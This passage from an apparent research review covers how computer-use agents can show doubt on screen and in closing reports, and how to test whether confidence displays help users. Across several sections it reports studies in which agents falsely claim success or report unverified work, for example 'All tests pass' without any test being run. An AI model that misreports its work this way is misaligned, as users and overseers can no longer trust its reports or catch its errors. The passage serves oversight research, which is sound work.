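Reading a field back confirms only what it contains. An agent may confirm that the address field contains "14 Mill Road" and still have the wrong office, so the display should state exactly what the agent checked. "Address matches the last order" is better than "Address checked".

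### What users and designers asked for

Two papers report the same study of what people want from computer-use agents. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) summarises it and also reports separate work on tools for designing agents. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of what participants thought. Their combined evidence on what people want comes from 8 practitioners and 20 users.

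The researchers reviewed existing agents and drew up a list of design topics, which they revised after interviewing the eight designers, engineers and researchers. The final 21 topics cover the user's request, explanations of the agent's activity, the user's control over it, and the user's expectations. The model's uncertainty appears as one example under the topic of showing the agent's reasoning.

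The 20 users then gave tasks to a simulated agent. A researcher in another room moved the mouse and typed, while the participant watched the screen and could press a button to interrupt. Half the participants booked holiday homes and half shopped online. The researcher made some tasks go wrong on purpose. In one, the agent kept repeating the same steps while looking for a tablet in a colour that the shop didn't offer. In another, it chose the wrong dates and carried on without acknowledging the mistake.

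The participants' requests were mostly about decisions. One didn't want to hear that the agent was clicking the only button on a page, but did want to know whenever it had to decide something. Others wanted it to point out any change to an agreed plan, or to mark where on the screen an error was. One asked to see the path the agent hadn't taken, to know how far to go back if the choice was wrong.

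Participants disagreed about how much detail the agent should show. Many expected to do other work while it ran, and some of them wanted to see its progress or whether each step had succeeded. One wanted the option of hearing nothing until the end. Another suggested showing only the main points, with more detail for anyone who asked. Familiarity with the task also mattered. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted the agent to go through the registration step by step, even though little was at stake.

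Participants also disagreed about how the agent should handle ambiguous requests. Some were happy for it to guess when the possible outcomes were similar. Others feared they would never learn that there had been a choice. One participant pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough if nobody is watching.

These are opinions from employees of a single technology company who had already seen or used such agents. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the requested features would help people catch mistakes, and preferences can be misleading. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed mostly preferred percentages, but percentages then showed no advantage in the experiment. Some requests also assume that agents can recognize their own mistakes, which they often can't. For example, participants wanted the agent to report its errors, but it can't report that it chose the wrong dates if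 it hasn't noticed.

### A window that changes colour

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, tested a display for people who are busy with something else. Sidekick is a program that monitors an agent while it works in the background. A small window stays on top of the user's other work and shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a thumbnail of the agent's screen, and a colour.

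The window's colour depends on how many steps in a row have failed. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action and checks whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. A step fails if nothing changed or the wrong thing happened. The window starts green, then turns yellow after more than three consecutive failures, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent. Chang and colleagues based these thresholds on the errors they saw while developing the program.

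When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick summarises what has happened since they left. A voice describes the completed actions while the matching screenshots play, with marks showing where the agent clicked and typed. Users can choose text instead of speech. The agent stays paused during the summary, so the screen doesn't change while the user catches up. Afterwards, Sidekick marks older changes on the screen in green and recent ones in blue. If the user keeps watching, Sidekick reads out the agent's comments as it works and highlights the items they mention.

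In the experiment, 30 people solved two-digit arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent put two wrong scores in each column of 16. Participants earned 3 points for a correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for a wrong one, while each arithmetic answer gained or lost one point. They worked in eight-minute sessions, doing both tasks without an agent in the first and last, and using each of three displays for two sessions in between. The displays were an ordinary chat window, the chat window plus a small window with a text summary and a colour that never changed ("peripheral text"), and Sidekick.

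| Average per session | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent monitoring per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

About half as many errors remained with Sidekick as with either of the other displays, and both differences were statistically significant. Fewer errors explain most of Sidekick's scoring advantage over chat in the spreadsheet. Correcting an error turns a loss of 12 points into a gain of 3, so 1.2 fewer errors add 18 points to the score, close to the actual difference of 19.5. Fewer errors explain only about half of Sidekick's advantage over peripheral text. The rest probably comes from more cells being filled in, perhaps because users noticed sooner when the agent was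 stuck.

The total score with Sidekick, which also includes the arithmetic, was significantly higher than with peripheral text but not significantly higher than with chat (p = 0.079). Subtracting the spreadsheet scores from the totals leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick and 69 or 70 with the other two, a difference that also wasn't significant. Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick did not disrupt the main task, but 30 participants are too few to rule out a small disruption. Some participants found the display distracting, and one would have preferred a simple colour available on request.

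Participants rated Sidekick as more helpful and better at letting them notice errors in time. But their trust in the system, confidence in completing both tasks and perceived workload did not differ significantly between the three displays. As with the clarifying questions in *Is That Clear?*, trust ratings alone would not have shown the reduction in errors.

The experiment didn't isolate the colour's effect, because Sidekick also had thumbnails, spoken summaries, replays and automatic pauses. Twenty-one participants said the colours clearly signalled the agent's state, but the colour rule looks poorly suited to the planted errors. A wrong score typed into the right cell may count as a failed step, but if the next few entries are correct, the count of failed steps resets and the window stays green. The colour would be more useful for spotting an agent that had got stuck. The thumbnails, summaries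 and replays may have done more to reveal the wrong scores.

Only one participant said that the unchanging colour in the peripheral-text display "made it seem everything was fine", but Sidekick's green could mislead people in the same way. It means that there haven't been more than three failures in a row, not that the work is correct. An agent could fill in the wrong office address and stay green for the whole order. A neutral colour with the word "Running" would be less likely to suggest that the work is correct, and green could be kept for results that the agent has checked.

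The colour also depends on how well the second model judges the screenshots. In *CURA*, a model that judged single screenshots did no better than guessing. Comparing two screenshots is easier in some ways, since an unchanged screen is obvious, but the model still has to read a score and compare it with the source to spot an error.

People may pay less attention outside the experiment. Chang and colleagues chose a penalty that would encourage participants to keep watching, because in pilot tests people overlooked the agent's errors when penalties were smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when penalties were larger. Participants also had reason to look for mistakes because one in eight of the agent's entries was wrong and they saw their score after each session. Someone whose agent has placed 20 correct orders in a row may not look at the window at all.

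### The ink order on three screens

Three screens from the ink order show how the message should change with the kind of doubt.

On the delivery page, the account lists 14 Mill Road and 3 Station Road, and either could be "the office". A poor message would be "Confidence: 62%. Continuing to checkout." The user can't tell what the 62% refers to or what to do about it. A better message would be "Two saved addresses could be the office: 14 Mill Road, used for the last two ink orders, and 3 Station Road. Which one is right?" This gives the user the evidence, and they can answer with one click. The agent can add that it won't place the order until the user chooses, and keep "Address: not chosen" on screen in case they miss the question.

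The signal for this message has to come from the part of the agent that interprets the request, because a click score would only measure how accurately the agent can select an address.

On the product page, "Add to basket" is right beside "Buy now", and the agent's sampled clicks are split between them. The agent should zoom in and take new samples before involving the user. If the new samples land on the same button, it can click without telling the user anything. "71% sure this is the right place to click. Continue?" would be a poor message, because the user's approval won't make the click more accurate.

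If the samples are still split, the agent could outline both buttons and write, "These buttons are too close together to click reliably. Please click 'Add to basket', and the agent will continue from there." The user has to do some work, but a stray click on "Buy now" could cause much more trouble. Without the message, the outlines might look like a recommendation to press either button.

Suppose the agent presses "Place order" on the last page of a checkout and nothing changes. "No response. Trying again" is a poor message, and trying again is dangerous because the shop may already have taken the order. A better message is "The shop has not confirmed the order, but it may have gone through. Checking the order history before trying again." This is accurate and doesn't ask the user for information the agent can find itself.

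If the order history shows the purchase, the agent can report the order number and address. If nothing appears after a few minutes, it could write, "The order history does not show this order. It may still be processing. Should I wait or place it again?" The user can then decide whether a delay or a second cartridge would be worse.

Sidekick's colour rule would react too slowly on this page. An unchanged screen counts as a failed step, but the window would stay green through three failures and the agent would pause only after the ninth. An agent that kept pressing "Place order" might have submitted nine orders by then. The rule suits steps that the agent can safely repeat, such as opening a menu. When the agent tries to make a payment or send a message, one unchanged screen should be enough to pause it and change the display.

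## Reporting doubts after the task is finished

A user who comes back after the agent has finished usually finds a final answer, a short summary of how the agent got there, and a trace they can open. The model writes the answer, the summary and much of the trace, so these can repeat the mistakes it made during the task. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without being attacked, includes an example similar to the ink order. The agent tells the user it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

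*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that in simulated customer service, the agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system independently. That check may explain the lower rate, but one set of tasks isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

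Errors can also go unnoticed in a report that is mostly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports to software developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support. It also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, and found that 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

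### How much of the work a summary covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, the closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are unavoidable, because a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action.

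The gap means a user can't reconstruct the work from the report. When a model tried to list the types of action in a session from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A thin report isn't a warning sign either, since reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced all three records to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

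drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

where a step "fits" if it appears in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to find the ink, compare sellers and place the order, but skips the comparison. If its report mentions all three steps, the whole report fits the plan and two-thirds of it fits the log, so the drift is 0.33.

The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But drift rose as agents departed from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The formula accounts for part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so drift can't be positive. However, the formula doesn't force drift to be positive when an agent abandons its plan, and it usually was positive in those sessions. An agent that changes course may report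 something closer to what it meant to do than to what it did.

The study can't show how many claims were false. A language model labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by the log, but in a sample of 99 claims, it labeled 67% as supported, while a human coder labeled 36% as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's labels. The claims checked by hand include "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had searched the test files for text but never run them. A desktop agent's claims could be even harder to check, because its log may record where the agent clicked but not what the click did.

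### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

If the summary is unreliable, the user has to check the work, and the trace is supposed to make that possible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, the research interface that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Magentic-UI also shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

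In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them went on to find the correct answer. The aquarium also has separate prices for Washington state residents, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

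Another task was to put a pizza in an online basket. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items, and the participant read and believed it, but the basket contained only two. These findings show that people can accept a wrong result even with the log in front of them. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the findings don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

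The second study compared three shorter accounts of a finished task. The first was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second was a written answer with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots, like citations. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements it had met. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

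| Account | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the list of requirements may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan and leaves out the details. For example, "Find the cartridge, choose the office address, pay" looks reasonable even if the agent chose the wrong address. But some participants felt lost when they couldn't see the process, and they went back to the full trace more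 often with the list of requirements than with the other designs.

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark marked it as unknown, and a red cross marked it as contradicted by the evidence. The researchers made these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a copy of the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

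### Reading the effect sizes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results:

g = correction for small samples × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the standardized difference is −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

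| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed the error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

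The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

The average change in confidence understates the problem. With the ordinary display, participants who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, those figures were 4.71 and 4.82, so doubt no longer helped them identify wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the rows of green ticks may have contributed.

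With 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The interval for the time to find errors includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and the result could be due to chance, because it is based on 22 missed errors, some of them by the same people, and was one of several comparisons. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but with so few answers, the true change in the share caught could be as much as about 28 percentage points in either direction. The study does show that users mistake a reasonable plan for a correct result, but it was too small to measure how often.

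Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a different design in *HANSEL*, and their study gives some support to the pattern. They analysed 96 web runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. Their system picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. Fourteen people each used the system on four tasks and an ordinary display, with source links and a full trace, on four others.

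Participants who submitted a correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the live pages and 168 with the ordinary display, a statistically significant difference. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the live pages and 17 of 28 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Average confidence was much higher with the live pages, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. So in both studies, better-organised evidence seems to have made people faster and more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

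### What a closing report should contain

A useful closing report would cover what the agent did, what it assumed, what it checked and how, what it did not check, and what the user can still undo. The studies support some of these parts better than others, and none tested all five together.

The account of what the agent did should come from the final state of the shop or file, because the pizza log shows the risk of relying on the agent's description. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly concludes that it is unsafe to rely only on a model's own progress reports when a program can read the state from trusted records. For the ink order, the program could copy the order number, product and address from the shop's order page.

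Agents would probably catch many of their false claims of success if they looked at the result before reporting. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on operating robots. Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed attempts and Codex at the end of 71%, usually without looking again. A fresh model that saw only the last images the agents had received recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Screenshots may be easier or harder to judge than a robot's camera images, so developers would have to test this on computer-use agents.

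Giving a second model the agent's whole conversation is less promising. The models Advani tested as judges never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false claims of success from real successes, partly because they took confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. They also did poorly when Advani removed the agent's messages and left only the users' requests and the results of the agent's actions. Showing the second model the order page itself therefore seems safer.

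Agents should list their assumptions because people often missed them in the aquarium task. Participants in the second study praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. But the display in the third study also listed assumptions, and people caught no more errors with it. With a list, users can at least see a choice they can correct, which they can't in a summary that mentions only "the office address". The list should start with the assumptions that would cause the most harm if wrong.

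As with on-screen messages, whenever the agent claims to have checked something, it should name the evidence, and in the final report it can also link to the screenshot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking every claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking claims that no action verified. They did not test this proposal on users. The report should not use a green tick alone, since it can make a false claim look verified.

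Software can also check the report before the user sees it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record of the work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same underlying model was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector had detailed coding records, and the same team labelled the test claims, so its results on desktop tasks could be worse.

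There is less evidence for listing what the agent did not check. One participant in the second study preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other designs suggested unjustified confidence. As with the on-screen version, a program should compile the list of unchecked details from the log and include only those that matter.

The advice on what can be undone is only a proposal. The second and third studies and the HANSEL study all had participants judge answers to questions, so there was no purchase to cancel. Four people in the first study asked for a way to return to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. After a purchase, the user needs to know how to reverse it and by when.

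### Two reports on the ink order

Suppose the agent placed the order while the user was away and had to guess which address was the office. A poor report would be:

"I've ordered your usual printer ink to the office address! I've verified everything, and it's on its way."

Every step sounds reasonable, which is what led participants to accept wrong answers. The user can't tell from "the office address" that there were two, and "everything has been verified" gives them nothing to check. Adding "95% confident" would make it worse, because agents tend to overrate their finished work.

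A better report would begin, "Ink ordered, but please check the address." Several participants in the first study looked mainly at the final result, so a doubt that appears only in the trace may go unread. The rest could be as short as this:

| Part | Text for the user | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Done | "Order 48213: one black high-capacity cartridge, £32, to 14 Mill Road." | The shop's order page |
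| Assumed | "Two saved addresses could be the office. I chose 14 Mill Road because your last two ink orders went there. The other is 3 Station Road. I took 'the usual' to mean the cartridge in your last order." | The alternatives the agent recorded when it chose |
| Checked | "After paying, I opened the order page. It shows the product, price and address above." | The log, with a link to the screenshot |
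| Not checked | "I did not check the delivery date or whether the shop has the cartridge in stock." | A comparison of the log with a fixed list of details |
| Can still be undone | "You can change the address or cancel free of charge until 6 pm today. After that, you would have to return the ink." | The shop's cancellation page |

The address appears under both "assumed" and "checked" because reading it back can't show that it is the right office.

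The cancellation deadline in the last line also determines when the agent should send the report. A user who normally reads the agent's messages the next morning would miss a 6 pm deadline, so the agent should send this report to their phone as soon as it has placed the order. If the shop doesn't allow cancellations, reporting a doubt afterwards can't replace asking the user before paying.

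## Testing whether a confidence display helps users

A well-calibrated confidence score with a high AUROC can still fail to help users, because they may ignore it or respond by redoing correct work. A display helps if people who see it accept fewer wrong runs without rejecting many more correct ones, and measuring this requires an experiment with users.

### Setting up the comparison

The experiment needs runs whose outcomes the researchers already know. Users' reports can't establish those outcomes, because people report only the failures they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a failure was plausible but said they hadn't experienced it rated it as less noticeable than people who said they had. Some people in the first group may have experienced the failure without noticing it.

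Researchers can record real agent runs, check each result by hand, and ask participants whether they would accept it. Every run should appear in every condition, with different participants judging it in each, because some errors are much easier to spot than others. Otherwise, a display could look good just because its runs contained the obvious errors.

The share of wrong runs should be close to what users will meet in practice. Participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and in the Sidekick experiment saw errors far more often than someone whose agent gets one order in 50 wrong would, so they had more reason to keep checking. But an experiment with a realistic error rate needs many runs. If 5% of runs are wrong, it takes 600 runs to get 30 errors.

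Researchers should randomly assign participants to one of three groups. The first sees no display, the second sees the real scores, and the third sees scores shuffled between runs. The shuffled scores cover the same range as the real ones but don't indicate which runs are wrong. The third group matters because a display can make people warier of everything, as Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges seem to have done. Because shuffled scores could mislead people, researchers should give this group test accounts and tell them afterwards that the scores were meaningless.

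A before-and-after comparison is easier to run but harder to interpret. *Safety Nudges* (2026) flagged risky chatbot answers for two weeks and showed the flags to users only in the second. In the first week, 8.7% of users' messages after a flagged answer asked for evidence, checked the answer or challenged it. In the second week 10.8% did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Recording the hidden flags was useful because it gave a baseline for the same kind of answer. However, everyone saw the flags in the second week, so even a clear change could have come from a week's practice with the chatbot.

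For each run, the researchers record whether the participant accepted it, how long the decision took, and how serious a mistake would have been. Overreliance is the share of wrong runs that participants accepted, and underreliance is the share of correct runs that they rejected or redid.

### A worked example

Suppose people judge 100 runs without a display and the same 100 runs with one. All the numbers here are invented.

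| | No display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs accepted | 65 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Wrong runs accepted | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 14% |

With the display, people catch 12 more errors and reject 5 more correct runs. Whether this is a gain depends on M, the extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it, and R, the cost of rejecting a correct run:

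saving per 100 runs = 12 × M − 5 × R

The display saves time if M, the time lost to a missed error, is more than about 0.42 times R, the time it takes to redo a correct run by hand. If R is five minutes and M is an hour, as it might be for a wrong payment, the display saves 695 minutes per 100 runs. If M is only one minute, the display wastes 13 minutes per 100 runs. If users also spend 10 seconds per run reading the display, M has to be more than about three and a half minutes for the display to save time.

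The result also depends on how often the agent is wrong. The next table leaves out reading time and assumes that people react to the display the same way at every error rate.

| Wrong runs | Extra errors caught per 100 runs | Extra correct runs rejected | The display pays off if M is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 5 | 0.4 × R |
| 5% | 2 | 6.8 | 3.4 × R |
| 1% | 0.4 | 7.1 | 18 × R |

So a display that is useful for an unreliable agent can become a nuisance when the agent improves.

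Using a single average for M can hide the errors that matter most. A display might help people catch 12 wrong fonts but not the one wrong payment. It is better to add up the harm from each missed error and list the most harmful ones separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly weights each of an agent's rule violations by severity, and keeps the result out of its overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare but serious harm. But its weights run only from 0.25 to 1, which is too narrow a range here because a wrong payment might take an hour to undo, 180 times as long as a wrong menu that takes 20 seconds.

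Comparing real scores with shuffled ones shows how much of the improvement comes from the information in the scores. Suppose people shown shuffled scores accepted 60 correct runs and 18 wrong ones. Wariness alone would account for six of the 12 extra errors caught, and a permanent warning to check everything might have caught as many. Only the other six would be due to the information in the real scores.

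A study with one hundred runs per group can detect a drop in overreliance, but it is also too small to show whether the display makes people reject more good work. The drop in overreliance would be 40 percentage points, give or take 23, so it is probably real. The rise in underreliance would be 7 points, give or take 10, so there might be no rise at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, each group would need about 290 judgements of correct runs, and more if each person judges several.

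### Preventing errors and catching them

To test whether a display helps people steer the agent away from a mistake before it happens, researchers need to have participants supervise a working agent rather than show them recorded runs. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies by having 48 people supervise agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

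The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. With plan-based strategies, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the rest. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

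Counting prevented errors and caught errors separately can reveal a benefit that a measure of overreliance misses. Suppose a display prompts users to correct the agent's plan early, so that only 20 of 100 runs go wrong instead of 30, and users still accept 80% of the wrong ones. The number of accepted errors falls from 24 to 16, but a researcher who reported only overreliance would conclude that the display did nothing, because that rate hasn't changed.

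### What logged behaviour reveals

Participants in an experiment know that someone will mark their judgements, so they may check an agent's work more carefully than usual. To find out whether people check it in ordinary use, a developer has to rely on logs. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested which records of behaviour are informative. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a defect in the other two. These silent defects are the closest equivalent to a computer-use agent placing an order that goes through but sends ink to the wrong office.

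Participants left 43 of the 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it, so asking users how confident they are in the result is a poor way to find out whether they checked it properly.

Counting checks doesn't work well either. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants ran at least one check beyond the required tests, but often not one that could have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, a targeted check produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it.

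A developer should log the user actions that could reveal a specific mistake. If the agent guessed the office address, for example, opening the list of saved addresses is better evidence that the user checked it than just opening the trace.

Time was a better sign. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time, so some of the difference came from noticing the error. Developers testing a computer-use agent should measure the time up to the user's decision and leave out any repairs.

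People who fixed the defect also spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, though some may have been waiting for the agent to make a repair. Typing speed and cursor movements did not distinguish the two groups. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing measurements did not reliably distinguish them either, so there seems to be little reason to monitor users' bodies.

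One survey question, about participants' own checking, did help, but only for comparing the same person's ratings, not for comparing different people. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they fixed the defect.

The study also shows how the design of a test can change its results. After the first three tasks, participants saw how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, but users seldom get such feedback outside a test, so a test that gives it may make them look more careful than they are. The order of the tasks may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that an obvious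 mistake makes users more careful only briefly, because the second figure comes from six people. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another.

### Trust over repeated use

A single session can't show how people respond to a display after they have seen it be wrong. The best evidence on this comes from outside computer use. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Drivers used it on up to seven days, and each evening they compared the estimate with what they had earned.

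Two of the tool's four versions showed a low, average and high estimate, and one of those two also used more cautious wording ("a driver following this schedule will earn" instead of "you will earn"). The last column of the table gives the modelled chance that a driver would use the tool at least as much after a day when earnings fell short of both the estimate and the driver's own expectations.

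| What the driver saw | Trust before use (1–5) | Chance of continuing after a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the week | 3.34 | 32% |
| Average for each day | 3.63 | 60% |
| Range | 4.18 | 50% |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 59% |

On the first day, drivers trusted the plain range significantly more than the weekly average, so a test that ended then would have favoured the plain range. By the end of the trial, trust no longer differed significantly between the versions. The daily averages and the cautiously worded range were significantly better than the weekly average at keeping people using the tool, even though neither had raised trust at the start. Perhaps these two versions gave drivers more realistic expectations.

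Drivers' experience with the tool mattered as well as its presentation. They trusted the tool more on days when they felt their earnings had at least matched its estimate. On those days, they were also about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it, even at the same level of trust. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two affected their willingness to follow the recommendations for the rest of the trial.

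Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the study, and dropout rates differed across the four groups. Drivers who lost trust may have left without reporting it, which would make those who remained look more satisfied than the full group. The study also measured whether drivers kept using the tool, but not whether they followed it on the right days. A confidence display that keeps people using an agent could be increasing their overreliance on it.

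The drivers learned every evening whether the estimate had been right. Someone who orders ink may not find out about a wrong address for a week, so their trust can stay high long after the mistake. Errors may also be too rare to show up in a short trial. If the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, more than a third of users will see no error in their first 20 tasks. A trial has to last long enough for most users to discover at least one mistake.

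### Showing a track record instead

A display could show how often the agent has succeeded on similar tasks, as in "Correct in 45 of the last 50 orders from this shop", instead of the agent's rating of its own work. The figure comes from results, so the model's overconfidence can't inflate it, and users may find a count easier to understand than a percentage.

Results from Rabanser and colleagues support looking for an alternative. They had 15 models attempt each task five times and rate their confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. On simulated customer service tasks, their ratings also generally distinguished successes from failures better. The ratings did not improve in this way on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and those of some of the newest models distinguished successes from failures less well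 than those of older models.

Repeated attempts also show when a track record would be informative. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as

consistency = average over tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. If its developer can identify the kinds of task it fails, the developer can warn users about them by showing its track record. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. Its track record is 60% for every kind of task, which is accurate but doesn't help users decide which runs to check.

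The main difficulty is deciding which tasks count as similar. In the ink order, an invented record might look like this:

| Past tasks counted as similar | Correct | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online orders | 940 of 1,000 | 94% | 92% to 95% |
| Orders from this shop | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 97% |
| Orders where two addresses could be "the office" | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

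The first group gives a precise estimate, but most of its orders had no ambiguous address, so the estimate is a poor guide to orders that do. The last group is the most relevant but too small to give a reliable estimate. A developer who wants to make the agent look good can also choose the group with the best record.

An agent's success rate may differ between tasks that look alike to a person. Gemini 4 Argon's results on Linux would have been a very poor predictor of its results on an iPhone system. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are also still sensitive to how a request is worded, so even "order the usual ink" and "reorder the ink we normally get" might have different success rates.

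Developers can test a grouping the way they test a confidence score, by checking whether its past success rates match the results of new runs and separate good runs from bad ones. The track record must use checked outcomes, not the agent's own claims or a lack of complaints. Rabanser and colleagues tested models rather than users, so we don't yet know whether a track record would help people make better decisions. Developers could test this by adding a track record to the experiment as a fourth condition.

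### Signs that a display is failing

A confidence display that helped users in testing can stop helping them later. Developers can look for signs of this in the logs if they keep checking the outcomes of a random sample of runs.

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
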